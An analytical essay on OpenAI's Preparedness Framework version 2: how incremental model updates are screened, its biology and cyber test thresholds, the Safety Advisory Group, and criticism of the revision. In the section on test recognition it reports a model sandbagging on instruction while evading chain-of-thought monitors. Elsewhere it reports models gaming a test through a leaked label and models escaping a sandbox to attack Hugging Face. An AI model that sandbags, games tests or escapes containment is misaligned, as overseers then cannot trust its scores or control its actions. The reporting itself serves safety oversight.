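Suppose OpenAI tests 40 updates a year and 2 of them cross a threshold. A screen that catches 90 percent of crossings would catch 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 a year and miss 0.2, or one every five years. If it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 38 updates, it would produce 3.8 false alarms a year. About two thirds of the resulting 5.6 deep dives would find no crossing. The table compares this screen with two others, also using invented numbers.

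| Where OpenAI sets the indicative threshold | True alarms a year | Crossings missed | False alarms | Deep dives that find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a low score: catches 99%, wrongly flags 30% | 1.98 | 0.02 | 11.4 | 85% |
| In the middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 68% |
| At a high score: catches 70%, wrongly flags 2% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 35% |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, spent 18 days on one outside assessment, from first access to final report, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). If every deep dive took that long, the middle screen would require about 100 days of investigation a year and the most cautious screen about 240.

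More frequent releases make the problem worse. If OpenAI doubled the number of updates to 80 and still only 2 crossed a threshold, the middle screen would produce 7.8 false alarms, and 81 percent of deep dives would find nothing. When crossings are rare, even a good screen leads to a long run of fruitless investigations. Such a run isn't evidence that the screen is too sensitive, though a team might well want to raise the screen's threshold in response.

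Nobody can calculate the real error rates of OpenAI's tests. To estimate recall, evaluators would need many models known to have crossed a threshold, and there is direct proof of that for few models, if any.

### The biology tests and their scores

ProtocolQA Open-Ended contains 108 questions about published laboratory procedures. Each question includes a procedure with a serious error added and a description of the failed result, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI adapted the test from multiple-choice questions by FutureHouse, a research organisation, because short written answers are harder and more realistic.

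TroubleshootingBench has a similar format but uses procedures that aren't available online. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures from their own work, altering several steps in any that came from a publication, and then wrote three questions on each. The questions are meant to test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally pick up in the lab. OpenAI believes that a lack of this knowledge is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological threat.

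The other two High tests cover virology and tacit knowledge. The virology test has 350 questions from SecureBio, some with images. The tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI had already listed both tests, along with ProtocolQA, in its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2.

The Critical tests require more original work, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments on proteins and viruses. The table lists the indicative thresholds and the scores from the August and September 2026 cards.

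| Biology test | Level | Indicative threshold | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | Updated Sol and Luna both above |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | High | 54% | Updated Sol 44.14% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | High | 80% | Updated Luna 82.97%, counting refusals as successes |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 36.4% | Astra 48.44% |
| Packaging of a viral carrier used in gene therapy | Critical | 0.600 | Astra 0.528 |
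| Effects of mutations on a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | Astra 0.40 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 0.75 | Astra 0.45 (helpful-only version) |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | Critical | 9.40 (lower is better) | Astra 12.58 (helpful-only version) |

Most of the High thresholds are set at about the 80th percentile of PhD scientists' scores. Only nineteen scientists took ProtocolQA, so its threshold of 54 percent is roughly the fourth-best score. Twelve took TroubleshootingBench, so its threshold is about the second- or third-best score. With a few different volunteers, either threshold could have been several points higher or lower.

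The models' scores are uncertain too. If the 108 ProtocolQA questions are a random sample of the problems OpenAI cares about, the standard error of a 44 percent score is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 108), or nearly 5 points. The 95 percent range is then about 35 to 53.5, which only just excludes the threshold. Luna's 82.97 percent on the 60-question test has a similar margin of error, so it is statistically indistinguishable from a score a little below 80.

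These margins make the effects of small updates hard to track. Comparing two versions on the same questions is more precise than these ranges imply, but a 4-point gain on a test of this size could still easily be due to chance.

### Which thresholds OpenAI publishes

OpenAI publishes its indicative thresholds for biology and explains where they came from. It calls its thresholds for the newer Critical tests preliminary and says they were difficult to set. It set three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

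OpenAI disclosed less about cybersecurity. In the August document, it wrote that Sol was above the High threshold on a set of hacking challenges and on CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications with real vulnerabilities, but it didn't state either threshold. It also didn't say what score would indicate High in simulated attacks on whole networks. The updated Sol completed 83.3 percent of those scenarios, compared with 92.3 percent for the older GPT-5.5, although staff had no result for Sol on one scenario.

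AI self-improvement is harder to reduce to a score. OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on OpenAI's own researchers, and no exam taken by outside experts measures that effect. In July 2026, OpenAI devoted about eleven pages of the GPT-5.6 card to the category and concluded that all three models were below High. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, separates the tests OpenAI used to assess the High threshold from "additional informational assessments". It rates GPT-6.2 Astra High and GPT-6.2 Sol below High.

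The separation is useful because readers can tell which results counted towards the rating. It also makes the choice of tests important, because OpenAI can report a striking result as informational without having said in advance what score would worry it.

An outsider needs more than a published threshold to check a result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a standard for describing such tests. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA for o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and its account of another biology test met 8 of 22. OpenAI's reporting was no worse than its competitors'. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

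### When nearly every model passes

A test can rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold only while some models still score below the test's cutoff. Once nearly every new model scores above the cutoff, the test is saturated and would flag all 40 hypothetical updates, including the 38 that hadn't crossed any threshold.

Evaluations can quickly become too easy. OpenAI chose 63 hacking challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, one of its earlier coding models, had rarely solved. By August 2026, the updated Sol scored 97.06 percent on them, and in September OpenAI retired them along with CVE-Bench.

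OpenAI was also considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test. It said TroubleshootingBench might be "approaching saturation", although Astra had got about half the questions wrong. A test evidently stops being useful well before models reach 100 percent, presumably because they already beat most experts and some of the remaining questions may have no clear answer. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still included TroubleshootingBench at the end of October.

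OpenAI mainly responds by writing harder tests. This complicates screening incremental updates, because earlier models have no scores on a new test. To learn how much Astra had improved on the new biology tests, OpenAI needed scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on them as well.

When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as if it has. In 2025 it decided to treat gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High in biology, as it had done with ChatGPT agent. This lets the company require High safeguards without first proving that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. OpenAI also treated the updated Luna as High in cybersecurity, although Luna scored below the threshold on CVE-Bench.

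This is a sensible way to handle saturation at the High level, but some users face restrictions they may not need, and OpenAI never finds out exactly when a model reached the High threshold. After that, the High tests matter much less for later models in the same family, and OpenAI has to rely mostly on the Critical tests.

The same caution is far more disruptive at Critical, where Version 2's guideline was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. A company would therefore have a strong reason to want clear evidence first, so the Critical tests need to keep distinguishing between models for as long as possible.

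### When the proxy stops matching the danger

A model can do well on a test without having the dangerous ability, or do badly despite having it. OpenAI found problems with its proxies when it tested Astra.

In one Critical test, a model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Only one did, but the test was meant to hide that from the model. OpenAI found that some interim versions had inferred it from a label in the testing software containing the phrase "single_true". Astra itself scored zero, against 7.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the test only required naming the right protein, picking one at random would score about 20 percent. Astra's zero may therefore reflect how it interpreted the task more than its knowledge of biology.

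In another test, models had to produce DNA sequences that would bind strongly to certain proteins, and a prediction program graded the sequences instead of a laboratory experiment. OpenAI worried that a model might learn to imitate the program's mistakes, and that it would become increasingly hard to distinguish this from real progress in biology.

In September, OpenAI retired the two tests it had used four weeks earlier to conclude that the August update was below Critical and to skip the remaining test. The conclusion was probably still right. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 0.30 on the new human-protein test (threshold 0.60) and 0.43 on the coronavirus test (threshold 0.75). But the evidence for the August decision was weaker than it appeared at the time.

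Memory can also distort a score. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 percent. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI thought such knowledge might have inflated the results, so it built another version from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on that version too, which suggests that memory wasn't the main explanation.

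*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether a biology experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have memorized them. Using unpublished results does less to make the test relevant, because the experiments must be harmless enough to run and therefore differ from the dangerous work they represent. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation for the coronavirus test, which used viruses that could not reproduce.

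### When a model recognises a test

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, would undermine the screen. A model that hid its abilities would score low on every proxy, and the SAG might see no reason for a deep dive. OpenAI listed sandbagging as a research subject in version 2 of the framework. If a model sandbags, staff should find a testing method that overcomes it or rely on a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored.

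Both responses depend on somebody noticing that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's staff look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. When they instructed Astra to underperform and avoid detection, it could do so without the monitors catching it. The test was artificial, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Still, the result means that a chain of thought without such signs is only weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

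A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Scores on the High biology tests had also fallen slightly. Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging, but more as a general concern than because of those scores.

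A slight fall is weak evidence by itself, given the margins of error on these tests. SecureBio's separate assessment had mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on the group's virology test, about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and improved a little on a test about human pathogens. It did worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised knowledge. That doesn't look like a model deliberately underperforming across biology, although a model that can recognise OpenAI's tests might also recognise SecureBio's.

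Outside testers can help by using questions and methods that played no part in the developer's training. OpenAI has brought some in for this purpose, and the GPT-5.6 card includes a section on sandbagging tests by Apollo Research, an evaluation group. If an incremental update scores lower than its predecessor on a dangerous capability without an obvious cause, staff could also keep using the older score until they have explained the drop, though version 2 doesn't include this precaution.

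### How often deep dives have checked the automated tests

Version 2 describes deep dives as "periodic" but sets no interval. The SAG decides when it needs one. OpenAI commits to outside evaluation only if it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish how many deep dives the SAG has requested, how many contradicted the automated scores, or how many updates were released without one.

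The best public evidence comes from outside testers. SecureBio assessed at least four OpenAI releases in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and the model covered in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. An earlier SecureBio assessment used GPT-5.4 for comparison. For Astra's cybersecurity rating, OpenAI's own experts attacked hardened browsers and operating systems, and the security company Irregular ran further tests.

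These were all major releases. OpenAI reported no outside biology or cybersecurity assessment of the August update to GPT-5.6. This pattern is reasonable if small updates really do change little, but it means outside assessors are least likely to check the automated tests in the cases where OpenAI relies on them most.

The outside assessments also overlap with the OpenAI tests they are supposed to validate. One of OpenAI's High tests draws on SecureBio's virology questions, and several of SecureBio's other measures are automated question sets. Agreement between SecureBio's results and OpenAI's is therefore less reassuring than agreement with a study of novices working in a laboratory, which would come much closer to measuring the High threshold itself. However, SecureBio also includes questioning by virologists and longer tasks, such as reproducing published biological AI tools.

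SecureBio nevertheless found an important problem in GPT-6.2 Astra that a capability score would not have revealed. It received an early version with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off, and asked it for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The model refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, whereas earlier models tested the same way had refused them all. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, four days after it got access. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every request, eleven days before the public release.

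## What the Safety Advisory Group decides about an update

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence, including test results, and recommends whether to release an update. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides.

### Coverage, capability and safeguards

The SAG may have to consider an update at three points. The first is when it is unclear whether the framework covers the update. For example, staff might disagree about whether a modest improvement in coding counts as an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. OpenAI gives the SAG the "final determination" here. This is the group's strongest formal power, because on most other matters it can only recommend. OpenAI doesn't say what evidence the group should have, and may not yet have run the dangerous-capability tests at that stage.

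If the framework covers the update, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the update has crossed a capability threshold, and recommend safeguards if OpenAI hasn't already put them in place and assessed them. If the automated test scores are below their indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that the update hasn't crossed a capability threshold and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deep dive despite low scores if it thinks the tests were weak.

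If an update has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reads the Safeguards Report. The group considers how capable the model is, how someone could cause severe harm with it, and how much risk other companies' models already create. If it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it recommends deployment. It can also ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release, such as one limited to trusted customers.

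OpenAI doesn't list an outright refusal among these outcomes. If the group finds the safeguards insufficient, that should still stop the release of a model with High capability, because OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release. But the group is supposed to suggest what would make a release acceptable.

In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI told the Safety Advisory Group that pausing deployment or development was a last resort but might be necessary. OpenAI removed that statement from the group's instructions in version 2, but kept the instruction to make recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe harm. Version 2 mentions a halt only in the guidelines for Critical models.

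The instruction is sensible because OpenAI can switch off a dangerous feature and release the rest of the update. Staff may also be more willing to bring doubtful cases to a group that doesn't routinely block launches.

But the same investigation is more disruptive when releases are frequent. An 18-day outside assessment, like one of SecureBio's, would have taken up nearly two thirds of the four weeks between the original GPT-5.6 and its August update. To avoid disruption, the SAG might therefore ask for fewer deep dives as releases speed up. However, customers can keep using the old version while OpenAI investigates an update, so a delay affects them less than it would with a new product. The SAG could reasonably take that into account, although OpenAI doesn't mention it.

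OpenAI also has a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example because staff learn something new about a model's safety. The SAG then processes the report urgently, and its chair works with OpenAI's leadership on an immediate response.

Version 2 sets no deadline for a fast-track review and no minimum time for an ordinary one. A tight launch date could therefore leave the SAG little time to study the evidence, as the Preparedness team warned before the release of GPT-4o. In the beta, OpenAI expected the SAG to call for a safety drill at least once a year to rehearse for an emergency. In version 2, OpenAI gave drills a lower priority and said it would rely on continuously attacking its own safeguards instead.

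### Who can overrule the group

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designated person, appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one year, and leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI says this keeps some experience in the group while bringing in fresh perspectives. It also means members who often object to releases need the person they advise to reappoint them.

OpenAI doesn't say how many members the Safety Advisory Group has or require it to vote. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so the group could recommend an update even if most members had doubts about it.

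OpenAI did not name the SAG's members in version 2. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published the same day, identified the chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years and had led the group for two months. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had recently brought all its safety governance under the SAG.

Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model, whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and how much to spend on the framework. It can act without the SAG, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging discussion. On a strict reading, this weakens even the SAG's power over ambiguous coverage, because leadership could release an update before the SAG had ruled on it.

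Few companies would give an internal committee a veto over the chief executive, but an advisory group can still have influence. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, so there would be a record if the chief executive overruled it. How much influence this gives the SAG depends on whether employees and directors ask about that record.

The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions or require a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and request reports. According to Obsolete, the chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on this committee at first, but by September 2024 he had left and OpenAI had named Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. Altman's departure made the committee more independent, because it may have to review his decisions.

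The board had similar powers under the beta, but directors could more easily tell when to use them. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's 2023 promise that the SAG would send all reports to leadership and the board at the same time.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and the board | None specified |
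| What the board receives | Appropriate documents, without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", plus any reports its committee requests |
| Who makes final decisions | Leadership, but the board can reverse them | Leadership, but the board can reverse them |
| Whether leadership can act without the SAG | Yes | Yes |
| Who can request a fast track | The Preparedness team | Not specified |

The loss of automatic reports matters more for small updates than for major models. Directors will hear about a new generation of models and can ask for the results, but they may not know that a four-week update exists. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversaw "major model releases", which suggests that it did not usually oversee minor ones.

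OpenAI never illustrated how it would handle a disagreement among the SAG, leadership and the board. In both of the beta's worked examples, leadership accepts the SAG's plan and the board lets the decision stand. Version 2 gives no examples of the process.

### What system cards reveal about its decisions

The clearest public record of a SAG decision is the system card for o3 and o4-mini, published the day after version 2 appeared. These were the first models released under the new version, and OpenAI (2025) wrote that the group had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached High in any Tracked Category. OpenAI's later account of the gpt-oss release describes a similar role for the group.

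The decision was harder in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The system did not beat the expert baselines that OpenAI later used as indicative thresholds on ProtocolQA and the tacit-knowledge test.

OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. The experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and some of the system's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

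OpenAI chose the cautious rating partly because earlier models had already been close to High. It reasoned that several recent improvements could together take a model across the threshold, even if each looked minor by itself. OpenAI recognised this problem within three months of publishing version 2, and acted before the test scores made a High rating necessary. It could do so because it had thoroughly tested ChatGPT agent, a prominent new product.

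OpenAI said that "we" had made the ChatGPT agent decision, and a month later wrote "we have decided" to treat gpt-5-thinking as High in biology. In the system card for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with further training for coding, OpenAI attributed the gpt-5-thinking rating to a SAG recommendation. So "we" can describe a recommendation that leadership accepted, but it could equally describe a decision that leadership made against the group's advice, and a reader can't tell which.

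The GPT-5-Codex card also shows how a decision can carry over to an update. OpenAI kept the High rating in biology, enabled the safeguards from GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, and noted that the extra training was mainly about coding style. It found that the model was better at cybersecurity than its predecessors but still below High. This approach is reasonable when an update's main changes are well understood, and it means the SAG doesn't have to judge the same safeguards from scratch each time.

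Two later coding models show how quickly a rating can go out of date. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but expected models to cross that threshold soon. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

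These cards are good evidence that OpenAI rates at least some incremental releases in each category and sometimes errs on the side of caution. They are much weaker evidence about the SAG, because readers can't learn from a published rating whether members disagreed, how long they had to read the report, or whether they wanted more tests than they got.

### Updates that never reach the group

The SAG decides whether the framework covers an update when this is unclear, but someone else must first notice the ambiguity. OpenAI doesn't say who. It could be the researchers who trained the update, the product staff who want to release it or the safety staff who would have to test it, and these groups have different incentives and knowledge. If the first person to look at an update thinks it is clearly outside the framework, the SAG may never hear of it.

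Even a low error rate can lead to mistakes when staff make many of these decisions. Suppose they decide that 30 updates a year are clearly outside the framework, and each decision independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one mistake in a year is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. Most such mistakes would be harmless, because an update can need testing and still be below every threshold. But the SAG couldn't correct a mistake about an update it didn't know about.

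The group has some influence over updates it never sees. It approves OpenAI's threat models, descriptions of how a capability could lead to severe harm, which staff can use to judge which changes matter. It can also recommend longer-term changes and investments. A clear written rule for exempting updates would extend that influence, but the framework does not include one.

As another safeguard, any employee can report a possible violation of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate. To report one, an employee has to know both what the framework requires and what colleagues have decided, which may be difficult. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

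OpenAI could close much of this oversight gap with little effort by regularly sending the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a list of exempted updates, with one line on what changed, who judged it to be outside the framework and when someone last tested that model family. The SAG could then check a few at random, along with any that looked doubtful. OpenAI's promise to document the SAG's work doesn't cover exemptions that staff settle among themselves.

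### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team ran the evaluations under the beta, so it was the obvious candidate to make the first judgement. Version 2's appendix on decision-making assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board's committee, but none to the Preparedness team. OpenAI could therefore reorganise the team without amending the appendix.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the newspaper said OpenAI had divided the work among existing teams, with separate ones covering areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The timing attracted attention because OpenAI had recently disclosed that models under test had escaped a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing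 AI models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for all three Tracked Categories, who reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and said it understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August, when Constantin added OpenAI's response to *OpenAI preparedness team* (The Next Web, 2026).

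Constantin noted that nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams handled different risks. People disagreed about whether OpenAI still had a Preparedness team. The arrangement may not have been very new. In April 2025, after Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of preparedness, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams already shared the work.

Dividing the work by subject helps because a cybersecurity specialist is more likely than a generalist to notice that a hacking score looks wrong. But Constantin objected in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. An update can affect several risks at once, so someone has to look at all of it before deciding which specialists should test it.

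Jain would be well placed to do that, or to choose someone who could, because all the research leaders report to her. OpenAI also has an opportunity to write the job into its policy. In the same week as the dispute, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

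## What critics said the revision loosened, and the replies

When version 2 appeared, several experts praised its clearer risk categories, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments". *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article by Goldman and Kahn (2025), reports his objection that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Adler was still "overall happy" with the update, which he thought had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required.

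### Two kinds of fine-tuned model

"Tests of fine-tuned models" can mean two things, and OpenAI loosened its rules on both. Evaluators may fine-tune a model themselves, for example on virology data, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Or OpenAI may fine-tune a model to make a new product, and then have to decide whether to test that product.

In an earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler praised OpenAI as the only developer that had committed to testing "task-specific" versions of its models, which evaluators train to show how strong someone could make a dangerous ability. He doubted that OpenAI was keeping the commitment.

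In the beta, OpenAI promised to test a version of the model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, regardless of who would have access to it. In version 2, OpenAI ties the method to the access it expects attackers to have, and its only example of when to fine-tune is a release of the weights. For a model that people can use only through ChatGPT, testers need only remove the refusals and add good tools. That shows what the model can already do, but fine-tuning on specialist data might make it more capable.

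Adler's word "quietly" is fair. In the change log entry on how testers draw out a model's abilities, OpenAI says they will consider "a range of techniques" but doesn't mention that fine-tuning is no longer standard.

The best reply is that a test should measure the risk of the release in question. If ChatGPT's users can't retrain the model, a retrained version's score overstates what they could do with it, and OpenAI might restrict the product because of a danger no user could cause. But somebody could steal the weights, or OpenAI could later offer fine-tuning.

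Testing a fine-tuned version also gives some idea of what the next few updates could do. In the invented test used earlier, the indicative threshold is 70 and the released model scores 50. If a version trained intensively on biology scores 66, staff know that more post-training could bring the model within 4 points of the threshold. With only the released model's score, they would seem to have 20 points to spare.

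OpenAI may not have been running many of these tests on fine-tuned models anyway. The Financial Times reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. The company replied that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods.

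Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said more bluntly that OpenAI had ignored this part of the beta. If he is right, version 2 had less effect on OpenAI's testing than on the commitments outsiders could hold the company to.

The other loosening is footnote 6, which mostly exempts a model from testing if OpenAI derived it from one it had already found to be below High. The beta had no such exception. OpenAI can reasonably say that fully testing every variant would waste effort, but the exception would be much safer if OpenAI had kept the beta's promise to test models fine-tuned for the worst case. If the original model still came out below High after such fine-tuning, OpenAI would have good grounds for exempting later fine-tuned versions. Without that test, the original's rating is weak evidence of what fine-tuned versions can do, yet OpenAI relies on it to exempt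 them.

### Commitments that OpenAI dropped or weakened

OpenAI's requirement to test at every twofold increase in effective compute is the easiest loss to defend, because compute had become a poor guide to capability. But the requirement did make staff run tests whether or not anyone suspected a problem. A model with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor would have needed at least three rounds, at two, four and eight times the predecessor's compute. The loss of the beta's general duty to test after any non-trivial change in capability is more serious.

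Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with precautions, though it had previously ruled out anything above medium. The difference is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to risk after mitigation. Under the beta, OpenAI could already release a model with high underlying risk once its protections had brought the score down to medium. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new wording a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments but concluded that it made no functional difference.

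The revision changed the standard for success from a defined score to protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The new standard allows better evidence than rerunning the same tests, but Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI doesn't say how much assurance is enough.

The Low and Medium levels had little effect on releases, but they informed readers. In January 2025, OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion, CBRN threats and model autonomy, and could release it under the beta framework's ordinary rule. o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy, which showed readers that capability in that category was rising. Three months later, OpenAI reported only that o3 and o4-mini were below High in every category.

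Mowshowitz regretted losing the lower levels because they had let him place models on a scale. He had scored GPT-4 Turbo at about 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.8 for autonomy, where 1 was low and 4 was critical. He conceded that one could call the lower levels non-functional. They would have been more useful for a series of small updates, since a reader who sees "below High" five times in a row can't tell whether the sixth update is likely to reach High. OpenAI's test scores partly make up for this, but only for updates whose scores it publishes.

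OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside scrutiny and did not mention this in the change log. In the beta, it had promised that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations and mitigations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods, and that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would decide how often. Version 2 keeps only outside testing at OpenAI's discretion.

An outside tester such as SecureBio can report how well a model answers virology questions without checking whether OpenAI ran its own tests properly, which would take an audit. Version 2 does include independent audits for models at High, but they cover the security controls that protect OpenAI's systems and model weights.

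Stein-Perlman thought the new wording "weaker but more honest" because he believed OpenAI had also ignored its promise of audits. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI could also invite outsiders, give them very little time, and then disregard anything worrying they found.

OpenAI openly gave safety drills a lower priority than continuous attacks on its own safeguards. Such attacks are a good way to find a weak filter, but they won't show whether an executive would delay a launch. Drills test the people, and in the beta OpenAI had wanted them to prepare its emergency responses for "the pressures of our business or our culture". However, the yearly drill had only ever been a recommendation.

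### Persuasion and risks without a name

OpenAI said it would rely on investigations of misuse and a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, rather than track persuasion under the framework. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as ways of recording where AI-generated content came from.

Goldman and Kahn collected several objections. Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people living under authoritarian governments. But a safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, thought it was reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of use. He said persuasion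 was hard to measure before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon.

In the beta framework, OpenAI put tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) in the persuasion category. Version 2 still mentions both, but under Research Categories, which are risks OpenAI studies without measuring them for every covered release.

Mowshowitz made the strongest argument for keeping persuasion as a category. He guessed that it had failed the requirement that a harm be immediate or have no remedy, and he agreed with the premise that a company can worry less about harms that people can put right later. But he argued that people under the influence of an extremely persuasive AI might not want to put them right. At the beta's critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, and a public information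 campaign would do little to counter that persuasion.

His argument doesn't require OpenAI to test for ordinary propaganda. The beta's medium level for persuasion meant a model was about as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and OpenAI was removing the medium level from every category anyway. It could have kept persuasion with only the two highest levels. That would have answered most of the anonymous researcher's points, except the difficulty of measurement. Stein-Perlman still thought OpenAI was right to drop the category, because he was less worried about models changing people's views.

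The two also disagreed about "unknown unknowns", the beta's heading for catastrophic risks that nobody had identified yet. Mowshowitz considered it essential, because in version 2 OpenAI can add a risk only after somebody has recognised it. Stein-Perlman was glad it was removed, saying it had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. The heading required the Preparedness team to keep looking for such risks, but didn't ensure that the team would find them.

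### Weaker safeguards if a rival goes first

In version 2, OpenAI added a clause on what it calls marginal risk. Another developer might release a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has promised. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
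- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". The line Goldman and Kahn quoted, in which OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements, does not include the conditions for doing so.

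The reasoning behind the clause is sound if anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, because strict safeguards on an equally capable OpenAI model would then inconvenience honest users and stop few attackers. The argument fails if OpenAI's model is better or easier to use, since attackers would gain from switching to it.

The third condition should also prevent an unlimited race to the bottom, provided that companies measure safeguards in the same way. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 5, OpenAI could go down to just above 5. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it couldn't go any lower, because it would already be the less protective of the two. But no such scale exists. If each company used its own measure and judged the other less careful, both could keep lowering their safeguards in turn.

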